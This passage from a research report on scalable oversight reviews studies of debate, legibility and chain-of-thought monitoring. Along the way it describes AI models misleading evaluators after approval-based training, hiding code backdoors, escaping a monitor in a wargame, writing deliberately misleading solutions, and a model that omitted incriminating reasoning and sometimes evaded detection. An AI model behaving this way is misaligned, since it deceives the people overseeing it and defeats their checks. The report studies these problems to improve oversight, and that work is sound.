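Nearly all of these experiments fix how much the overseer reads, or how long they have, and measure accuracy, whereas L(g) is the length needed for a fixed accuracy. The results can still show whether a given length was enough. If overseers who read 900 words are right 80% of the time and the standard is 95%, then 900 words of that kind weren't enough. But we can't tell whether 2,000 words would have been enough, or whether no amount would.

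### Four games between an overseer and an opponent

The most direct attempt to relate successful oversight to the capability gap comes from Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had up to 14 language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it:

- In Mafia, one player has a secret role, and five others talk and vote to work out who it is.
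- In Debate, a judge reads a three-round debate between two models and picks a side. The judge is the overseer and the debaters are the opponent.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another reviews the code.
- In Wargames, one model plays an AI that wants to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates the story and decides whether the AI escaped.

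Engels and colleagues measured general ability using Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and pick the one they prefer. If one player's Elo rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's odds of winning are 10^(d/400) to 1. A gap of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1, or about ten wins in eleven games. A gap of 200 means about 3 to 1, and 800 means 100 to 1.

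A 400-point gap on Chatbot Arena means that people prefer the stronger model's answer ten times as often as the weaker model's, but the stronger model may not win games of Mafia at the same rate. Engels and colleagues therefore gave each model two more ratings for each game, one as overseer and one as opponent, based on its results against the other models.

The researchers expected a model's rating in a game to depend on its general ability in three stages. Below some minimum level, the rating stays flat because models can't really play the game. Above that level, it rises linearly with general ability. At some higher level, it becomes flat again because the model already plays as well as anyone can.

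One test of this used a counting game in which two players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a count that starts at zero, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The player who goes first can always win by reaching 1, 6, 11, 16 and then 21, because whatever the other player adds, the first player can bring the total of the two moves to 5. Models wrote programs to play this game, and their ratings roughly followed the three stages. Once a model has found the rule, more general ability doesn't help it play better. Ideally, more ability would also stop helping a system get bad proposals past an overseer. The proof checker Lean comes close to this, because a more capable author is hardly any better at getting a false proof past it.

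The four oversight games gave very different results:

| Game | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Opponent's rating as general ability rises | Estimated success of oversight at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster than the opponent's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

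The slopes determine how much a gap in general ability affects performance in the game. Suppose an overseer and an opponent of equal general ability each win half the time, and the opponent then becomes 400 points more capable. If the opponent gains one point in the game for every point of general ability, the overseer wins 9% of the time. If it gains half a point, the overseer wins 24% of the time, and if it gains nothing, the overseer still wins half the time.

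In Debate, the opponent's line is probably flat because extra ability helps the debater arguing for the true answer as much as the one arguing for the false answer. The line is steep in Backdoor Code because more capable models more often produced a program that met the game's technical requirements. When they did, the reviewer was no less likely to find the fault than in a weaker model's program. So this game doesn't show that code gets harder to check as its author becomes more capable, at least for simple faults in short programs.

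The low figure for Wargames also needs careful interpretation. The opponent gained little from extra ability, so most of the overseer's difficulty must come from the game itself favouring the opponent. Engels and colleagues found that weak and strong models tried similar strategies, which may be why the strong ones didn't win more.

### Chains of overseers

Engels and colleagues calculated the percentages in that table rather than measuring them in games. The percentages are for a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and oversees the next. The chain succeeds only if oversight succeeds at every step, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Using the lines they had fitted to game results, they chose the number of steps that made this product as large as possible.

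An invented example shows why the number of links matters. Suppose overseers and opponents both gain one game point for each general point, and an overseer is 400 game points ahead of an opponent with the same general ability. We want to oversee a system 800 general points above the model we trust.

| Links | Chance that each link holds | Chance that the whole chain holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
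| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Short steps are safer, but a longer chain has more places to fail. Engels and colleagues prove that adding links doesn't help if the overseer starts without an advantage. If the game strongly favours the overseer, the best number of links is about the rating gap divided by 174. This is close to the slow growth in L(g), where every hundred points or so adds one step. But each link here is a whole AI system, and a person would have to vouch only for the first.

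The estimates at 400 points are uncertain because the models in the study had ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, so no game had a gap of more than 274 points. The estimates assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the models tested without reaching the upper plateau. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest models did not significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest reviewers. Chatbot Arena is also an imperfect measure of general ability, since people may prefer an answer for its style.

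The 51.7% for Debate is higher than the figures for the other three games, but it is barely above chance. A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time in Debate, whereas random play would almost never succeed in the others. The slope for Debate is also rough, because Engels and colleagues used only 20 questions from each of four question sets. The judge improved with general ability on three of the sets and showed almost no change on the fourth.

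### Questions about a story the judge can't read

Earlier debate experiments had more encouraging results, but with a different kind of gap. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about science fiction stories they couldn't see. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. Two AI debaters had the story and argued for opposing answers over three rounds. They could quote from the story, and a program showed the judge whether each quotation was real.

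For comparison, other judges answered without help or questioned a single AI adviser, an arrangement called consultancy. The adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, and the judge didn't know when.

| | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

People who could read the stories had scored 89% on similar questions, though Khan and colleagues expected such readers to do better on the questions selected for their study. AI judges with the story scored about 92%. So debate brought human judges fairly close to the level of someone who had read the story, while AI judges without the story stayed well below that level.

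The debates were also short. Khan and colleagues limited each one to 900 words, while the median story had about 7,000 tokens, or roughly 5,000 words. Human judges therefore did almost as well with less than a fifth as much text. This is encouraging for the bounded regime, although 88% is still short of a standard of 95%. The judges also lacked only the text, and any of them could have closed that gap by reading the story for about twenty minutes, which wouldn't close a gap in ability.

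Khan and colleagues varied the debaters' strength by using different models and by having them write several arguments and submit the most persuasive. The AI judge was more often right when the debaters were more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. But in consultancy, where no one argues against the adviser, a more persuasive adviser made the judge less accurate.

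### When the judge is less able

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate also helps when the judge has the same information as the debaters but less ability. They took 128 questions from each of nine sets, which included mathematics, science, logic and questions about images. In the main experiments, the debaters were instances of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges were four AI models ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

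Debate beat consultancy on every set of questions, but consultancy is easy to beat when the adviser is wrong half the time. Debate compared less favourably with a judge answering alone. It helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, as in Khan and colleagues' experiment, though judges who could read the text themselves did at least as well without a debate. On the other questions, debate gave little or no advantage, even when the judge was moderately weaker than the debaters. Stronger debaters again made judges more accurate, but by less than before.

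Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use AI advisers. In consultancy, the judge found the adviser equally convincing whether it had chosen the right or wrong answer. With an opponent present, the judge was much better at noticing a wrong choice and slightly worse at accepting a right one. An overseer who mainly fears accepting bad proposals would probably prefer to have the opponent.

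### Debate experiments in 2026

Newer experiments mostly confirm that debate helps only in some settings, and give a better idea of which ones. Carro, Mester and colleagues (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, with three turns of up to 100 words each. About half the people started with a false belief about the topic.

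Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a single adviser. The difference between these changes is encouraging, but the final accuracy with debate isn't. The percentages for debate fit 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, and with so few people we can't distinguish 57.6% from guessing. Random guessing would also have raised that group's accuracy, from 41% to about 50%.

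Carro and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when groups of judges voted after reading the debate, with more confident judges' votes counting for more. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further. Judges who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time. An overseer could therefore act only on confident verdicts, but would then have to set aside many of the decisions.

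Results with AI judges were mixed. With no false beliefs to correct, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The study's title is therefore too sweeping. The larger models already knew most of the answers and had little to gain, so only the small ones were in the position of a weak overseer. They did badly, which fits Kenton and colleagues' finding that a judge must not be too weak.

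*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate on coding and logic problems, where one model proposed an answer, another criticised it, and a weaker judge decided. It found that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Three of the five model combinations met both conditions, and in these debate was significantly better than consultancy. In the other two, debate had no effect, and judges checked far less for themselves once a critic was involved.

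These conditions explain much of the earlier disagreement. A debater who can see the story can more easily recognise a wrong answer than a judge who can't. When both have the same information, any advantage the debater has depends on their relative ability, and the judge may be unable to check even a correct criticism. A wider gap makes the critic more useful but can also make its criticisms harder to check.

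Weak judges may find some formats easier than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. This format was 6.3% better than debate on average for the weakest judge, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse for two stronger judges. The comparison used only one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so it may not hold generally. Cooperation also lacks debate's protection against advisers who want to mislead the judge.

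### Approval without correctness

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answers. A company training an AI system often doesn't, and relies on people's approval instead. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people approve of, usually by using a second model to predict their approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affects the people who judge the answers.

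Wen and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They rewarded the second model for passing the two simplest tests available, because the evaluators mostly relied on simple tests of their own. Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators could see the passages and run the programs, but didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

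After training, evaluators approved the programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although hardly any more of the programs were correct. For wrong programs, the approval rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The programs had become harder to read, and the wrong ones were more likely to pass the tests the evaluators wrote. Evaluators also approved wrong answers about the passages more often, with the rate rising from 41.0% to 65.1% under one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% under another. The arguments for these answers were more consistent and used made-up or selective evidence more convincingly.

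Training favoured whatever got approval. Nobody had asked these models to deceive anyone, and they weren't trying to in the way an adversary would. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people much less often.

L(g) therefore can't depend on the capability gap alone. Training barely improved the models' performance on the tasks, so the gap hardly changed, but their wrong answers became much harder to catch in the same amount of time. An overseer might need far longer to check a system trained for approval than an equally capable one that wasn't. Developers should also be able to train in the other direction, by rewarding models for answers that a weaker reader can check.

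### How much a convincing explanation is worth

Wen and colleagues' results also show why a short explanation that convinces people isn't enough. Suppose overseers read an AI's one-paragraph explanations and accept 90% of its true conclusions, but also 90% of its false ones. The explanations haven't helped them tell which conclusions are true, and accepting nine in ten at random would have been just as accurate and faster. Someone who looked only at the true conclusions would mistake this for the bounded regime.

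An overseer's accuracy depends on the difference between the rates at which they accept true and false conclusions. If half the conclusions are false, an overseer who accepts 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones is right 90% of the time, while one who accepts 90% of both is right half the time. To be right 95% of the time, the overseer can accept no more than 10% of the false conclusions, even if they accept every true one. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted nearly half of the wrong programs.

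So a short explanation supports the bounded regime only if an equally skilful explanation of a false conclusion would fail to convince the overseer. The experiments with consultancy and debate test this by having an AI argue for wrong answers as well as right ones. An experiment doesn't test this if it only measures how many people understood or agreed with a correct explanation.

This matters more as AI systems become better at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition,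 four of them world champions.

Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more. Eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them didn't help the debaters significantly. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, and professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence. After five to ten months, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

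The AI seems to have won by writing more. It averaged 294 words per message and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation normally and about 12 under the limits. Across the groups in the study, the number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

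Accuracy seemed to matter much less. Counting only accurate claims predicted less well, explaining 75% of the variation. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the number of false claims.

The number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness, though. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made between four and five after coaching. The limited AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. The limits also changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

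These people were giving opinions on policy rather than acting as overseers. The study had no right answer to compare their opinions with, and they had no particular reason to check anything. Nobody argued the other side, so false claims were less likely to be exposed. But an overseer reading a long report from a single AI is in a similar position. If more claims make a report more convincing whether or not they are accurate, a longer explanation can increase the overseer's confidence without giving them more reason for it. Limiting its length might then improve safety as well as save time.

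### Turns and minutes

Researchers rarely measure how many steps or minutes an overseer would need to succeed. Wen and colleagues recorded time, but limited evaluators to 600 seconds per program. The evaluators spent an average of 540 seconds on each program before the model's training and 558 after it, yet made more mistakes after it. On the passages, they used the full three minutes in both cases. These times show that the evaluators hadn't become careless, but not how long they would have needed to recover their earlier accuracy. Wen and colleagues also didn't compare more and less capable evaluators.

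A few studies varied the length of the debate. Kenton and colleagues found that the number of turns had little effect on judges' accuracy. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a single criticism gave most of the benefit of a full debate. The decisive point may usually fit in one turn, which would support the bounded regime. But accuracy would also stay flat if judges couldn't follow the argument, because more turns wouldn't help them.

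*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) comes closer to measuring L(g), because it varies both the length of the debate and the strength of the judge. RLAIF is like RLHF, but an AI judge supplies the feedback. The researchers compared three formats: one debater's argument alone, that argument plus an opponent's reply, and both plus a rebuttal from the first debater. They expected the rebuttal to matter more to a judge that couldn't solve the problems itself.

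The rebuttal gave no advantage with the standard judge, but it did with a deliberately weakened one. Models trained with the weakened judge and all three turns were nearly as accurate as models trained with the standard judge and two turns. Still, the rebuttal made up for only part of the judge's weakness. The weakened judge's verdicts were less reliable from the start, and they got worse during training about as quickly as the standard judge's did.

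In this experiment, the less able overseer needed a longer exchange, as we would expect if L(g) grows. But the experiment compared only two judges, both AI models, and the longest debate had three turns. A much weaker judge might need a few more turns or many more, or might not be able to use them.

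## Explanations written for a weaker reader

A weaker judge may also do better if the stronger system writes with that judge in mind. Developers who reward a system only for right answers give it little reason to write this way. Researchers use "legibility" to mean how easily a reader can follow or check what a system writes. If legibility falls as systems improve, overseers could get long, confusing explanations even where short ones exist.

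### Prover-verifier games

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI models on school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI first rewarded a model only for reaching the right answer. The model solved many more problems, but began to solve each one in several different ways, so its solutions got longer. Later in training they became largely unintelligible. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging those from a less heavily trained model. The problems were the same throughout and each has a solution of a few lines, so the shortest adequate explanation hadn't become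 any longer, but the model no longer wrote anything close to it.

To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. Train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from every version of the prover so far.
2. Train the prover in two roles, chosen at random. In the helpful role, it earns the most for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly. In the sneaky role, it earns the most for incorrect solutions that the verifier rates highly.
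3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's examples, return both models to their starting state, and repeat.

The sneaky solutions became subtler from round to round. In the first round, one solution correctly found that Shawna is 9 but then gave 5 × 9 as 36. In the third, another gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic is right, but Shawna's age should be 3 × 3, so a reader who checked only the calculations would miss the mistake. The verifier has to learn to catch such mistakes, and the helpful prover then has to write solutions that a wary reader would still accept. Acceptance by a wary reader is a better training target than approval alone, since Wen and colleagues' models learned to mislead their evaluators when trained for approval.

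Kirchner and colleagues then had 75 contractors judge solutions in 45 seconds each, without a calculator or scratch paper, and collected almost 16,000 judgements. Over the rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged its solutions as accurately as the original model's, although the prover solved far more problems than that model had.

People also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, but this result comes from a pilot that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. Ten people saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected their scores. In the same pilot, people's accuracy did not improve significantly when the prover had no assigned role and was rewarded only for high scores from the verifier.

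Writing for a small model also helped people, which is encouraging because developers can run a small model millions of times without needing human readers. But the contractors could presumably have solved most of these problems in a few minutes. The 45-second limit stood in for a capability gap, and it may be a poor substitute for a gap so large that the reader couldn't understand the conclusion even after studying it for a week.

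Kirchner and colleagues also varied the size of the verifier, which is closer to varying the gap between overseer and system. Training went much the same way when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It broke down at a ten-thousandth, where one solution to the problem about Shawna's father rambled about "useful concepts" and concluded that he paid 385 dollars. Training also failed when the verifier was as large as the prover, because the verifier didn't become more robust and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check anything, but they say that poorly chosen training settings might explain both failures. If they are right about the weak verifier, there is a gap at this task beyond which training a system to be checkable stops working, however long its solutions are.

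### The price in accuracy

The helpful prover kept only about half of the improvement from training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put its final score at 60%, compared with 80% for training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. They thought the result might overstate the loss, because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and its proof to the reader. They suggested training a second model to rewrite the working.

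Kim and Lee trained a solver for correctness, froze it, and then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The translator also had a "sneaky" role, in which it argued for a wrong answer. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translator's versions got 56.9%. A single model trained with roughly the earlier method got only 22.3%.

This comparison exaggerates the benefit. Kim and Lee's single model had to write its proof without working the problem out first, which they acknowledge may be another main cause of its low score. The translator was also bound to keep most of the solver's accuracy, because they rewarded it for repeating the solver's answer. They needed to show that the translations were easier to check, but they didn't test this on people and report only that the translations generally became shorter and more structured.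 The models were also small and old by 2026 standards, and the translator was less than five times the size of the verifier.

Separating solving from explaining still seems right, because an overseer needs a reason to accept the conclusion, not a record of how the system found it. But the overseer may still lose some correct conclusions. If the solver reaches a true conclusion that has no short proof, the translator can repeat it without lowering accuracy. A careful verifier will still reject it, so the overseer can't rely on it. This hardly matters in school arithmetic, where every true answer has a short proof, so neither experiment tests whether deep results can be explained briefly.

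### Finishing a stronger model's reasoning

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, studied models without this training. They collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 openly available models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from a law school entrance test. They showed a weaker model progressively longer openings of a trace and recorded whether it could finish the problem. A trace scores highly if the weaker model can make good use of it at every stage, not just once it contains the answer.

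In the study, more accurate models wrote somewhat less useful traces, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh of the twelve for usefulness. But Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, next in accuracy after the two GPT-OSS models, ranked first and third. The correlation between the models' accuracy and usefulness rankings is only about −0.17, which could easily be chance. So the study is weak evidence that stronger models are harder to follow by default.

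The relationship with length is clearer. Longer traces were more useful to the weaker models, with a correlation of 0.68. GPT-OSS-120B wrote concisely and may have left out steps that it didn't need but a weaker reader did. A developer who trains a model to write less, perhaps to save money, may therefore make the model harder to oversee.

Roytburg and colleagues also asked small models to judge whether traces were right. On mathematics, the small models raised fewer false alarms with traces from the models that had scored well for usefulness. On science questions, this relationship disappeared after a correction for length. Roytburg and colleagues think the small models lacked the necessary facts. If a trace states that a certain compound is unstable and the reader can't judge whether this is true, spelling out the logic around it won't help. The study used no human readers, so we don't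 know how many of its findings apply to them.

### Small students and strong teachers

Developers often train a small model, the student, on solutions written by a larger one, the teacher. This is called distillation, and it offers another way to see what weaker readers can use. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025), ten students from two model families trained on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. Some learned from long solutions that included reflection and second thoughts, and others from concise ones. These are the average scores of one family on five mathematics tests:

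| Student's size (billions of parameters) | Trained on long solutions | Trained on short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14 | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32 | 73.0 | 59.3 |

In the other family, students of up to 3 billion parameters also did better on short solutions, and students of at least 8 billion did better on long ones. Some of these differences are small, and one of the five tests is so short that a single problem is worth 3.3 points. But all ten students fit the pattern, so it is unlikely to be chance.

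The smallest students also learned less from the strongest teachers than from weaker ones. The student with half a billion parameters scored 20.4 after learning from a teacher with 3 billion and 16.9 after learning from one with 72 billion. The largest student in that family did better with the larger teacher, scoring 59.5 rather than 53.0.

Size may matter partly because of what a student already knows. Long solutions hurt a 1.5-billion-parameter student specialised in mathematics much less than a general student of the same size. Li and colleagues suggest that small students lack knowledge of the subject, which would make the effect of size partly one of inferential distance.

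Training on a mixture of long and short solutions can work better than training on either kind alone. When one in five of its training solutions was long, the 3-billion-parameter student scored 45.9, higher than with short solutions only. *MiCoTA* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses teachers of intermediate size and solutions of intermediate length. *MI-Distillation* (2026) blends a concise model with a reasoning model to produce a range of solutions, then selects those that are informative but not too hard for the student. This method improved on strong existing ones.

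It is less clear how much long material a small student can tolerate. In its review of earlier work, *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites a finding that small students get sharply worse when trained on even a little of it. That is hard to reconcile with the successful one-in-five mixture. The paper also reports that small students don't always gain from the strongest teacher.

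Length may not be the cause. Li and colleagues took the long and short solutions from different models, so the solutions also differed in style. Training on the long ones mostly changed how likely students were to use words such as "wait" and "but". A small student might learn to express doubt without learning when doubt is warranted, and a long solution with no false starts might have suited it better.

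### What a student can say about an overseer

These experiments are well suited to studying L(g) because researchers can give the same solutions to readers of nine sizes. They also suggest that a weaker reader may need a simpler method, not just more steps in the original one. If so, explanations needn't get longer in proportion to the reader's weakness.

The short solutions were better for the small students, but they weren't adequate. The smallest student averaged only 19.5 after studying them, while the 32-billion-parameter student from the same family reached 73.0 with the long ones. These experiments don't show that any length would have brought the smallest students up to a fixed standard, so they don't measure L(g).

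Learning a skill also differs from judging one conclusion, because a student has to become able to solve new problems, while an overseer has to accept or reject a single proposal. Judging is often much easier. For example, anyone who can multiply can confirm Cole's factors of 2^67 − 1 without getting any better at factoring. But judging can also be harder, because a student who learns only from correct solutions gets no practice at spotting wrong ones. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess ideas were learning a skill, so their scores don't measure how well they could have judged a single move that came with a good explanation.

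The explanations that teach models best may be the hardest for people to follow. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with summaries, explanations written afterwards and correct traces produced by an ordinary algorithm. Models learned most from DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning, but people rated it the hardest to understand and the most demanding to read. People found the algorithm's traces clearest, but models learned least from them. A developer who chose explanations by how much they taught a small model could therefore end up with the ones people find hardest to understand.

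Kirchner and colleagues found the opposite when the small model judged solutions. Solutions that were easier for it to check were also easier for people to check. So a model that checks solutions is probably a better stand-in for a human overseer than one that learns from them, though this rests on one experiment with school arithmetic.

### The written reasoning of frontier models

The text discussed so far was mostly meant for a reader to use. Developers are also interested in a model's reasoning trace, often called its chain of thought, because it may show what the model is trying to do.

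*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by 41 researchers, many of them at leading AI companies, gives two reasons why monitoring a model's chain of thought might work. Models may tend to think out loud, and on hard enough tasks they may have to. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which pass information through a fixed series of layers to produce each token. Results from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes something down and reads it again. A long enough chain of steps therefore has to go through the text, much as most people need paper to multiply two ten-digit numbers.

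That doesn't guarantee that people can understand what the model writes. Korbak and colleagues think they usually can, because models first learn from human language, but they warn that this could change. Rewarding a model only for results does nothing to keep its writing readable. Rewarding it for reasoning that looks good may make that reasoning a less accurate record of how the model reached its answer. New designs may also let models reason more without writing.

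Readable reasoning can already be misleading about how a model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. The models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent-looking argument each time. At least one of those arguments had to be wrong, so a fluent explanation did not show that either answer was correct.

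### Measuring how readable the reasoning is

In 2025, the reasoning of leading models still looked very readable by one measure. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had an AI grader score the reasoning of five models on difficult problems that they had solved correctly. The models scored between 97.3% and 99.9% for legibility (whether the person who asked the question could follow the text) and between 95.3% and 99.4% for coverage (whether the text contained all the reasoning this person would need to reach the answer).

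A trace that gets full marks for coverage comes close to meeting this report's definition of an explanation, so the result is good news for overseers, but it has two limits. The grader was a strong model judging what a person could follow, and nobody tested this with people. Emmons and colleagues also chose not to penalise wordiness or wrong turns, so a trace that would take a week to read can get full marks. The scores therefore don't show how L(g) behaves.

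Other measurements found far less readable text, but at least one of them was misleading. An earlier paper reported that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was often gibberish. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, by the blogger nostalgebraist, describes a rerun of the paper's experiment with the same code but a different company running the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, the share of reasoning traces scoring 5 or more fell from 35% to 0.5%, and the model answered slightly more questions correctly. The first company had probably been running a damaged version of the model. The original researcher agreed that the new results undermined some of the paper's conclusions.

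### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and called it the most capable model it had broadly deployed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. The Stack quotes OpenAI's more detailed report as finding significantly lower monitorability across most output lengths.

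This is a serious finding about oversight, and it is more credible because OpenAI had no commercial reason to publicise it. But it isn't evidence that Astra's conclusions take more steps to explain. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's definition of monitorability, which is about how much incriminating information the chain of thought contains when the model misbehaves. A model could write in clear English and still score badly because it left that information out. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That would fit Korbak and colleagues' argument that models have to write more down when tasks are hard.

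That argument could weaken as designs change. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which runs information through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more reasoning between written tokens. Several safety experts told the magazine that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people couldn't read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard. With such designs, the written reasoning could get shorter as systems improve, and an overseer would be badly wrong to take this for the bounded regime.

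### Shorthand, depth and concealment

A model's reasoning can be unreadable because the model uses its own compressed notation, because the conclusion really depends on a great many steps, or because the model leaves out or disguises something. Only the second cause affects whether explanations must get longer. The first can be addressed by translating the notation, and the third requires a more honest system or an independent check.

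Nobody has shown that depth caused any of the unreadable text described above. The arithmetic solutions had short equivalents, DeepSeek-R1's gibberish mostly disappeared when the model ran on another company's computers, and OpenAI's measure for Astra concerns missing information. This doesn't mean that depth is rare, since most of these studies used problems with known answers, and many of those problems have fairly short solutions.

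Researchers could start to separate the causes by replacing the strange passages with plain language and letting the model continue from there. A commenter on *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* points out that a model may not use its gibberish at all, may use it in a way that ordinary words could replace, or may depend on it. If the model still reaches its answer, the plain version contains whatever it needed. If it fails, the translation may have missed something in the original passages.

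The next step would be to give the plain version to weaker readers, shorten it as far as possible, and mix in equally skilful arguments for false conclusions. If a 300-word trace is unreadable but readers of a 400-word translation judge correctly 95% of the time, the problem was the notation. If they need 40,000 words, the problem is more likely to be the depth of the argument. Researchers could repeat this with the hardest problems each new generation of models can solve, and see whether the necessary length keeps rising.

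Testing for concealment requires a different comparison, because a translator can't restore facts the model left out. Testers would need cases where they already know a fact that matters to the overseer's decision, such as that a program deletes a customer's records. They could then check whether the model's explanation mentions the fact, and whether the model omits such facts more often when they would lead the overseer to refuse. If it omits them equally often whether or not they would lead to a refusal, it is probably just poor at explaining.

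Even the test for depth can only give an upper limit on L(g). Readers might need a 40,000-word explanation today because nobody has found the concept that would shorten it to 400, just as Boolos's inference needs a very long proof until someone supplies the right definition.

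## Reviewing software and research produced by AI agents

People already have to decide whether to accept AI work that they can't read in full. Often the problem is volume, where a competent reviewer could judge any page given the time, but there are too many pages. The problem can also be depth, where the reviewer can't follow the reasoning on even one page. Adding reviewers helps with volume, because they can divide a long program between them, but it hardly helps with depth if none of them can follow the argument. We could find out which problem a reviewer has by giving them a random page and as much time as they want to judge it.

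### A million lines in eleven days

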